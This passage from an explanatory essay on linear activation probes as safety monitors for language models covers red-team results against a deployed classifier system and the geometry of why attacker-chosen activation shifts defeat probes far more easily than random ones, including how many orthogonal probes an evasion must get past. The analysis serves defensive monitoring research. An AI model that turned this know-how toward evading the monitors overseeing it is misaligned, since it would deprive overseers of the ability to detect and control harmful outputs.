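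In a month of tests on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. The second stage cleared more than 99% of those, so the combined system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. They attacked by writing prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would resist attackers who can inspect or change activations.

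Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for several subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect a relevant request, an older model answers it. In the system card, Anthropic judges these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, but that judgement covers the whole system and does not show how much a linear probe would contribute.

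### Prediction 3

Prediction 3 rests on the fact that capacity averages over random projections, while an attacker chooses the direction. Nobody appears to have measured margin, N_crit and resistance to attack for the same probes, so the prediction is untested. However, the results in this section illustrate how much the direction of a shift matters.

For the hypothetical probe in the first table, the average harmful request scores 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold. Moving all harmful requests that far against the weight vector would cut detection from 75% to 50%. By the earlier calculation, a random shift in 4,096 dimensions would typically have to be 64 times as long to change the scores as much, and it would be as likely to raise them as to lower them.

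Distillation and instruction tuning behaved more like random shifts. Neither was intended to target the probes, and the ranking barely changed even when the direction between the classes rotated by 35 degrees. Typing errors don't deliberately target the probes either, but the shifts they cause may not be random with respect to the probe. Jailbreaks are closer to chosen shifts.

Attackers with access to a model's internals have defeated monitors of this kind, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested theirs largely against attackers who did not adapt. Good results on prompts collected in advance therefore do not guarantee any minimum level of performance against someone trying to evade the probe.

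### What better probes can and cannot fix

Retraining can correct a rotation as well as a displacement, as long as the classes are still separable. In the transfer study, probes trained on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher in AUROC than the original probes had on the base models. But retraining needs labelled examples of whatever has changed, and it cannot recover information that the activations do not contain. He et al. tested this with letter ciphers. Their probe was not much better than chance when the model could not read the cipher. After they fine-tuned the model to read it, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 without retraining.

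Training the same probe many times and keeping the best run reduces error only slightly. In the Gemini study, picking the best of 100 runs lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the simplest probe design to the best one lowered it by 3.9 points.

Using several probes can help if they make different mistakes. When two probes separate the classes equally well and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the separation by √(2/(1 + ρ)). For the imaginary probe, a correlation of 0.5 would raise detection from 75% to 87%, but a correlation of 0.9 would raise it only to 77%. Consistent with this, Anthropic's researchers found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave the best results.

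Using several probes helps less against a shift chosen by an attacker. Averaging linear probes at one layer gives another linear probe with its own margin. A monitor could instead flag a request whenever any one of its probes does, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. If *k* probes point at right angles to one another and the activation is ε away from each boundary, the shortest shift that gets past them all has length ε√*k*. With sixteen such probes, the shift would need to be only four times as long as with one. Probes that point in nearly the same direction would add almost no protection, and each extra probe brings its own false alarms.

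Nonlinear probes can follow a curved boundary, but that doesn't help if they use the wrong token. A small neural network at the last token lost 12.5 percentage points to typing errors, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0. A gently curved boundary also doesn't remove the gap between random and well-chosen shifts.
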